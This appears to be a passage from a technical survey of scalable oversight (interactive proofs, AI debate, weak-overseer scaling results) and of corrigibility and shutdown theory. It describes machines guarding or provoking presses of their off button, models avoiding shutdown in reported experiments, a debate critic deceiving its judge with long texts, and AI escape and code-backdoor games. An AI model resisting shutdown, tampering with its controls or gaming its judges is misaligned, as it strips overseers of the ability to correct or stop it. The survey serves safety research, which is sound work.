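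The formula for ρ* does not include independence or delay. Li and Lu assume independence from the start and illustrate its importance with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose safety interlock failed after its designers moved it into the machine's own software. Delay also matters. Suppose a supervisor can recognise every kind of fraudulent payment but needs ten minutes to react, and a payment becomes irreversible after one second. The formula gives this supervisor the same ρ* as one who reacts at once, although the slower one cannot stop any payment. A theorem about such supervisors would need a condition comparing their reaction time with the time before the harm becomes irreversible.

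## Can a weaker system check answers it could not have found?

A supervisor who can stop a payment in time must still know which payments are fraudulent. Software testers face a similar problem when they have no source of correct answers. They can run a tax program on a thousand invented households, but they learn little unless someone knows what each household owes, which is hard to work out without the program.

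Many answers are much easier to check than to find. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but you can check a finished grid's rows, columns and boxes in a minute. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. Problems like these belong to NP, so a weak checker needs only the solution.

A finished grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution. Proving that a Sudoku has no solution is harder, because there is no grid to show and a list of every failed attempt could be too long to read. A checker who can ask questions can often verify the claim without such a list.

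### Questioning a prover who may lie

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may give false answers. The verifier chooses some of the questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai introduced it independently the same year.

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, illustrate it with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if renumbering the points of one can produce the other. A prover claims that two graphs are different, and the verifier tests the claim as follows:

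1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. Renumber its points at random and show the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph it came from, and reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose one graph is a chain, 1–2–3–4, and the other is a star with point 1 joined to each of the other three. The verifier shows the prover a graph with the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. No point has three lines, so the graph must come from the chain. A prover that can tell the graphs apart will always answer correctly.

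Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the chains 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3 are different. Randomly renumbering either one is equally likely to produce any of the 12 possible chains. The renumbered chain therefore contains no information about the coin, and the prover can only guess. The chance of passing k rounds is 1/2^k, which is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and less than one in a million after 20.

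Anyone can compare graphs with four points. For large graphs, the verifier still only has to renumber the points, but the prover has to recognise the renumbered graph. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method that does this for all graphs. *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

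Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover here as long as the coin stays secret, but a prover that could read the verifier's memory would pass every round.

### What one prover can prove

The class IP contains the problems that a verifier can settle in polynomial time by questioning one prover. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, so the verifier can settle every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

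The proof turns a long calculation into claims about polynomials and relies on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points. For example, the formula f(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 if x or y is 1 and 0 if both are 0, so its values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 3. Suppose the prover claims the total is 4.

The verifier asks for a formula for g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The correct formula, x + 1, would expose the lie because it makes g(0) + g(1) equal 3. So the prover sends a false formula, such as 2x + 1, which makes the sum 4. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 5. The false formula gives 11, but f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 5 + 1 = 6. The verifier would have missed the lie only at x = 0, where the two formulas agree.

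With 100 variables the sum has 2^100 terms, too many for any verifier to add up. But the verifier can replace one variable with a random number in each round, and then needs to calculate f only once, at the end. If the formulas have degree at most 3 and the random numbers are chosen from a billion values, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 300 in a billion. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and others used this method for counting problems, and Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE.

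A prover could use this method to convince a verifier that an 80-bit controller never opens a certain valve, and the verifier would not have to run the controller for millions of years. But the theorem puts no limit on how much work the prover may have to do, so an AI that can't do the long calculation can't act as the honest prover.

### Two provers and the halting problem

A verifier can check more by questioning two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin.

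Suppose the provers claim to have divided a huge list of party guests between two rooms so that at least 90 per cent of the pairs who dislike each other are apart. The verifier picks one of these pairs at random and asks each prover which room one of the two guests is in. Half the time, the verifier asks both provers about the same guest, and their answers must match. Otherwise, it asks them about different guests, and their answers must differ. If the claim is true, the provers can pass at least 95 per cent of the time. If no division separates more than 60 per cent of the pairs, they pass at most 90 per cent of the time, by Ji and colleagues' argument, provided every guest belongs to the same number of pairs. The verifier can therefore distinguish the two cases by repeating the test, without ever seeing the full division.

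Ji and colleagues studied provers who also share entangled quantum particles. Measuring these particles can give the provers results that are more strongly correlated than any advance agreement would allow, although they still can't send each other messages. This helps dishonest provers coordinate their answers, but it also lets the verifier set tasks that only entangled provers can do. Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle with such provers, and RE is the class of questions for which a Turing machine can verify a "yes" in finite time (*MIPco=coRE*, 2025). Mathematicians already knew that MIP* could not be larger than RE, but this limit seemed so loose that *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) calls it "seemingly silly".

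The halting problem is in RE. Ji and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any program into a game with one round of questions. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If it runs forever, no strategy wins more than half the time. So if the provers win the game 20 times in a row, the verifier can be almost certain that the program halts. The verifier's work depends on the length of the program's code rather than the number of steps it runs, which may exceed the number of atoms in the universe.

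This doesn't decide the halting problem, because the provers can lose even if the program halts. They may be dishonest or not know the winning strategy. To conclude that the program runs forever, the verifier would have to know that no provers could do better, and no program can work out the best possible result for every such game. Nor can any program calculate in advance how much entanglement the provers will need.

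*MIPco=coRE* contains a counterpart to the theorem, in which provers who share a mathematically more general kind of entanglement can convince the verifier that a program never halts. For some programs, these provers need infinitely large quantum systems. If finite systems were always enough, a program could detect every program that runs forever by searching through all finite strategies, which would solve the halting problem.

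### Debate between two AIs

These theorems require a mathematically precise question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE fails in general when the calculation depends on a "black box" such as human judgement. Suppose the question is whether an even number of 1,000 experts approve of a plan. A false report about one expert reverses the answer, so a verifier with one untrusted prover would have to ask all 1,000. If a second prover also knows what the experts think, it can point to the false report, and the verifier has to ask only that expert.

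*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AIs by having two of them argue about a question while a human judge decides which has given the most true and useful information. If both AIs play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas the same judge looking at an answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP.

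This is because the debaters can narrow a long calculation down to one step. Suppose A claims that the 80-bit controller is in a certain state after 2^80 steps, and B disagrees. A must then give the controller's state at the halfway point. If A's final claim is false, at least one half of the calculation must contain an error, and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 80 rounds only one step is left, which the judge checks.

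The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), A writes down the result of every logic gate in a circuit and B points to one that is wrong. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate B chose and 3 more to see that gate's inputs and output. No protocol can do much better in general, because the number of bits the judge reads must be at least the logarithm of the number of inputs that affect the answer.

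### Flaws that nobody can find

In practice, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A falsely claims that the number is prime. To support this, A divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. B can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so B knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to say which one, B would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a way to do this quickly on an ordinary computer. B can only guess, and A can then divide the chosen range into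 ten smaller ones and make the same claim about each.

Doubly-efficient debate (2023) avoids this by making A write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check given enough time. B then points to one faulty step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

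One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in that study. If B disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The full argument must be short enough to write down. This excludes questions that an AI can answer only by reasoning no person could follow.
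- The debaters must be able to predict people's judgements.
- The conclusion must not depend too delicately on those judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points, where K is a fixed number.

The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, settling one dispute with the constants in the published protocol takes about 20 million judgements, because the judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/600. A more efficient protocol could probably reduce this number a great deal.

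The 2025 version of debate, called prover-estimator debate, lets A break an argument into parts without writing all of it out. B only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. A picks a part and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. A earns a reward only if it is right, and the reward is proportional to the error in B's estimate.

In the example with ten ranges, suppose one range contains a factor and neither side knows which. B can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If A picks a claim and says that 90 per cent is too low, A will be right nine times out of ten. But A gains little each time it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, so it earns nothing on average and the hidden flaw no longer helps it.

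These rules set stricter conditions for honest arguments. A must be able to answer every part of the argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. If a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds do, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

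A will lose when defending a true claim that has no stable argument. In this respect, the protocol is like a sound checker that rejects some safe programs. B's work also grows by a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion for ten. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

Debate also requires two AIs of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how to use only one AI, the prover, if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgements and can survive errors in 1 per cent of them. To change it, the prover has to misreport more than 100. If the verifier chooses 500 of the questions at random and puts them to people, the chance of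 missing every false report is below 0.7 per cent. The rest of the protocol ensures that the prover reported the right questions and drew the right conclusion from the answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest legal contracts as a possible use, though contracts are often not robust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma.

### How often weaker overseers succeed

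Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models' general ability on chess's Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead.

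| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is the highest of the four games, but it is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The other three games don't give a guessing overseer this advantage.

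The estimates allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time works only about half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the figures from straight lines fitted to their results and did not observe such chains. In the backdoor games, even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, which makes the estimate of 10 per cent look rather low. The models also took adversarial roles only because a prompt told them to.

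*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments on when debate helps. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with hearing only the strong model's defence, though a simpler prompt halved the gain in one pair. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own after hearing it. Letting the two sides answer each other added no measurable benefit.

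Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues admit. But their result fits the theory, in which debate works because the judge checks the disputed step, so a judge who only summarises both speeches does not benefit in this way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions and rewarded those it thought were right. Without a critic, the model being trained soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the correct answers. The gain is small, but with a critic accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters because developers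 who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to deceive the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. The theorems don't account for this weakness because they assume a judge that checks one step and makes no mistakes.

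People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI. The share of right answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It barely changed when a single AI argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Groups whose members voted did best, and their share of right answers rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when some votes counted for more than others.

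These are real improvements, but guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is still a poor basis for an important decision. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Which tasks meet the conditions

The theorems about interactive proofs apply only to questions with a precise meaning. Two examples are whether a mathematical proof in Lean is valid and what a given program outputs on given data. With Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. With programs, a customer can rent a powerful computer and check a short proof that it did the calculation correctly. Chen and colleagues note that such proofs are already widely used. Most of them are secure only against provers with limited computing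 time.

The input must also stay the same throughout. Looking up a web page that an AI quotes in support of a claim is worthless if the AI can edit the page first. A related problem is that an AI's answers in a conversation can influence what a person asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore requires any limit on the chance of error to hold after every possible course of the conversation.

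Proofs that use two provers require that the provers not collude, but they differ in what counts as collusion. In the test with the party guests, the provers may plan their answers together as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. Developers can arrange this by running two copies of a model on separate machines. Debate also requires each AI to try to win. If both copies have learned to let certain false claims pass, the judge won't hear any objection to those claims, even if the copies have never communicated.

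Code review partly meets these conditions. Suppose an AI writes a change to a large program, and a critic says that one function now gives the wrong result for a certain input. The judge can settle this by running the function on that input, without understanding the rest of the program. But if the critic says that the change is not what the customer wanted, running the code won't settle the question, and the judge has to ask the customer.

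## Can a more capable system be corrected or switched off?

If a check shows that a system is doing something its owners don't want, they still have to change it or switch it off. Schneider's theory of monitors assumes that the program cannot tamper with the mechanism that stops it. But a system that can plan and act in the world might find a way to do so, and its goals might give it a reason to.

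In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. They studied agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

### Why a machine may interfere with its off switch

Suppose a machine gets 10 units of utility from a day's work and nothing if people switch it off. It expects them to press the off button with probability 0.5, so leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5. It could instead give up one unit of utility to guard the button, which would cut the probability of a press to 0.1. Guarding has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the machine guards the button. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell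 has pointed out, a machine can't complete its task if it has been switched off.

Designers could give the machine utility c for shutting down after someone presses the button. But if c is too high, the machine gains by getting people to press the button. Suppose the machine can also give up one unit of work to raise the chance of a press to 0.9.

| Utility of shutdown, c | Leave the button alone | Guard it | Provoke a press |
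|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

In this example, the machine leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. The smaller the penalty for tampering, the closer c must be to 10, the value of an uninterrupted day. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine that gains more from being switched off, but cannot reach the button, might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

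They looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

- The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent a press.
- It has no reason to cause a press.
- Any machines it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The best candidate in "Corrigibility" came from an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. If someone presses the shutdown button, the machine's utility is adjusted to match what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. The machine then shuts down when told to and won't give up any work to influence whether the button is pressed. But the method fails in two other ways.

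In one example, the machine gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The machine could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the compensation for a press would also be 10. The machine would therefore value building the arm at 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

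The other failure arises when the machine builds or programs other machines. Suppose it runs a building site and writes the software for the cranes. It will not delay its work by even a minute to make the cranes stop when the button is pressed, because the compensation cancels any utility it would lose if they kept moving.

Soares and colleagues proved only that this method fails. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman later described a safety layer for utility maximisers and proved that it keeps them correctable in a large set of model worlds. The proof excludes worlds with hostile forces strong enough to break the layer.

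These results do not require a machine more capable than people. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the 2015 results follow simply from maximising expected utility. The machine must, however, be able to affect its shutdown button and consider doing so, which is why Soares and colleagues say simple programs are easy to switch off.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has proposed a machine whose main goal is to shut itself down. Its containment prevents this, so it does useful work as a second-best goal. If it became capable enough to break out, it would switch itself off. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, compares this design to a pressure valve. The design has to avoid the danger that Soares and colleagues describe, since a machine that can't quite break out might try to provoke people into switching it off.

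### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a machine that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The machine can carry out a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow the action or switch the machine off.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly has an expected value of 6, because the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The human's decision gives the machine information it doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly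 better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the machine is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine that thinks the action is probably good will wait only if the human's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of the chance that the action is bad, so a machine that is certain will wait only if the human never makes mistakes.

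Sometimes a system is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Real people's mistakes are less regular than a fixed e. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

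Asking the human must also have no downside. In the first example, asking a human who judges perfectly gains 4 units more than acting alone. If asking used up human time worth 5 units, the machine would do better not to ask.

The game doesn't assume that the machine is more capable than the human. But a more capable machine may be more certain of what people want, which lowers the threshold. The lower threshold does no harm if the certainty is justified.

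In 2018 Ryan Carey argued that a machine may resist being switched off if its programmers gave it a wrong model of what people want. Suppose the model leaves out the possibility that an action is harmful. The machine then values acting at 10 and waiting for a human who errs once in a hundred times at 9.9, so it acts, and it would treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. If the action actually has a 0.6 probability of being good, worth 10, and a 0.4 probability of being harmful, worth −10, then acting is worth only 2 on average and waiting is worth 5.9. Carey argued that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on a small module that people can verify, not on the accuracy of the machine's whole model.

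Soares and colleagues had described a similar case. A machine programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out. But it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them. Both cases result from a programming mistake, which can happen at any level of capability.

### When each side knows something different

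The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files and a machine has obtained code to do it. The human knows which version of the operating system is installed, but only the machine knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

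| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. A human with version 1.0 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is −1. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because the average is +2. Always asking is worth 1 overall.

They do better if the machine asks before running new code but not before running old code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is new, so a human with version 1.0 avoids the crash. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

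If the machine could tell the human which code it had, the human would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it knows, the other can make all the decisions. But a little more communication can make things worse. In some games, a machine that always waits will almost never wait once one more possible message is added.

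Giving the human more information can also make the machine wait for the human less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine always waits if the human knows only the first digit. If the human knows the full version number, the best plan is for the machine to run one type of code without asking.

In all these examples, the human benefits when the machine doesn't wait, because the two have the same payoffs. Bypassing the switch becomes dangerous if the machine is wrong about those payoffs, as in Carey's objection. The machine only has to know something the human doesn't; it need not be more capable overall.

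### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked which kinds of preferences lead a machine to interfere with its off button, without assuming that the machine maximises a utility function. The machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one.

His first theorem has six conditions. The machine's preference between two prospects must not depend on what else is available. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z. It must favour higher chances of outcomes it prefers, and it must not care how probability is divided between equally good prospects. It must think at least one step ahead. It must care about the results of tampering but not about the tampering itself. If such a machine prefers carrying on to shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it prefers shutting down, it will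 try to get the button pressed.

The second theorem shows how hard it is for a machine to have no such preference. It adds a condition called completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the machine either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose a machine looks for facts and can have a short run or a long run, finding between 0 and 5 facts in either. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. If it considers a short run with 3 facts exactly as good as a long run with 2, then adding one fact to either run makes it prefer that run. Each short run can therefore equal at most one long run, so the machine has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one.

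The third theorem concerns patience. A useful machine should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it will shut down after today unless it spends the whole day preventing this. It can either find 50 facts today and then shut down, or find none today and 101 tomorrow, so it prevents the shutdown. A more patient machine would give up even more than 50 facts today to keep running.

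Thornley's theorems apply only to machines that can interfere with the shutdown button, but those machines need not be more capable than people. The difficulty comes from patience and detailed preferences, which also make a machine useful.

### Having no preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training machines to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST. The fact-finding machine would still prefer finding 5 facts to finding 4 in a short run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

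Having no preference between two things is different from considering them equal. Someone may have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, yet a pay rise of one pound for doctors would not settle the choice, as it would if they considered the two careers exactly equal. According to *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, implies that a machine never gives up anything to change its chances of running for different lengths of time, so it would not give up 50 facts to stay on.

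An old objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit them. A machine with a short run of 5 facts might trade it for a long run of 4, since it has no preference between them, and then trade that for a short run of 4. It would then have something it considers worse than what it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a decision rule that prevents any series of offers from forcing a machine into such a loss.

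In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that POST makes machines less useful. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained programs to collect coins on a small grid. The programs learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the program presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary program presses the button if doing so lets it reach more coins. A program trained as in the experiments presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand extra coins.

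This is a drawback, but it arises because the program has to prolong its own run. If people set the length of the run and tell the program, it can still do as well as possible in that time.

POST also covers only corrections that change how long the machine runs. Retraining a machine to look for different facts while it keeps running doesn't change the length of the run, so POST allows the machine to prefer a run in which nobody retrains it.

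### Would a real machine tamper?

Thorstad also rejects the condition that the machine is indifferent to tampering. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous, and a machine that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to ignoring the request.

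Thornley considered training machines to dislike tampering with their shutdown button, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough. A machine that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still make threats, install a decoy button or build a copy of itself that has no shutdown button. Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that any real machine meets its condition, but trainers would still have to find out whether theirs does.

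Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that machines may avoid shutdown in situations they did not encounter in training. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training cases. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for another new state that the machine can keep returning to. The altered function fits the training cases equally well, but under it a sufficiently patient machine avoids shutdown. With nine such states, shutdown is the best choice under at most about one in ten of the functions that fit the training cases.

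Thorstad replies that training does not make all these functions equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Alexander Turner and colleagues make a related argument from what happens under most rearrangements of a machine's goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this is little evidence of how the machine will behave. Counting goals gives a probability only if someone can justify the weight given to each goal. Neither counting argument assumes a machine more capable than people.

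Thorstad reviews some experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. Nothing serious was at stake in the task, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a machine has a lot to lose.

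### Learners that people interrupt

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains someone has to stop the robot and carry it inside.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 6 for sorting and 10 for fetching, but it rains half the time, and a trip interrupted because of rain earns nothing. A robot that averages its results will value going out at 5, so the interruptions will teach it to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes. If it could disable the button that interrupts it, it might learn to do that instead.

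Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as it would have without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning, a common method, has this property. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, even if someone forces the robot to do something else. Once outside, the robot's best action is to pick up a box, so its estimate for going out remains 10. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action actually taken next, so it learns a value of 5. They also show how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

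The proof requires that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to keep trying every action. It also models an interruption as replacing the robot's chosen action. If shutdown is instead part of the robot's surroundings, like the rain, the robot can still learn to avoid it.

The difficulty affects even very simple learners, so it does not depend on greater capability. Greater capability does not always rule out a solution either, since Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised learner with unlimited computing power.

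### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's earlier bounds on agreement favour a small set of objectives. His *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five values that are meant to satisfy all the conditions set by Soares and colleagues. He first argues that no machine that maximises a single stream of reward can meet those conditions in every setting where shutdown brings no reward, catastrophes still bring some, and the machine can get the most by tampering with its reward. These premises nearly guarantee the result, because they make tampering the action that maximises reward. The machine has to be able to tamper but need not be more capable than people.

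Nayebi's solution is to score five things separately and give the safety scores much larger weights than the task score. The weights below are invented but satisfy his conditions.

| What the machine scores points for | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for permission | −1 or +1 | 10 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or +1 | 6 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 5 |
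| Doing the task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

A machine that acts without permission loses 20 points. It can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from the scores for truth, irreversible effects and the task, so it waits. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy in a single round of the off-switch game is always to wait, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. This holds even if the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't. Unlike the machine in the original game, this one waits no matter how certain it is or how often the human errs.

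Nayebi's guarantee sets no limit on the machine's capability, but it follows almost directly from rewarding the machine most for waiting. The weighted scores also add up to a single number, so the guarantee depends on what the reward counts rather than on having more than one reward. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible machine can still do harm, for example if the human approves a bad action.

The hard part is measuring things like truthfulness. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most

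C × (planning error + 4 × measurement error),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and a penalty of at least 0.5 for any irreversible effect, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 16 per cent. Although the paper's abstract describes the measurement error as an average of squared errors, the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A measure that is accurate on average may be badly wrong in a rare situation, and a capable machine might seek that situation out.

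The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker than it looks. It uses a discount factor γ, which means that a point in the next round is worth γ points now. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than

2 × (sum of the weights) × γ/(1 − γ),

which is the most the machine could gain in later rounds. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight, because the first three weights are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Larger weights do not help, because they increase both sides. For ten rounds, the limit on the chance of a violation also includes a factor of more than 400 million, so the errors would have to be minuscule. As stated, the theorem covers only machines that care very little about the future, and by Thornley's argument such machines are not very useful.

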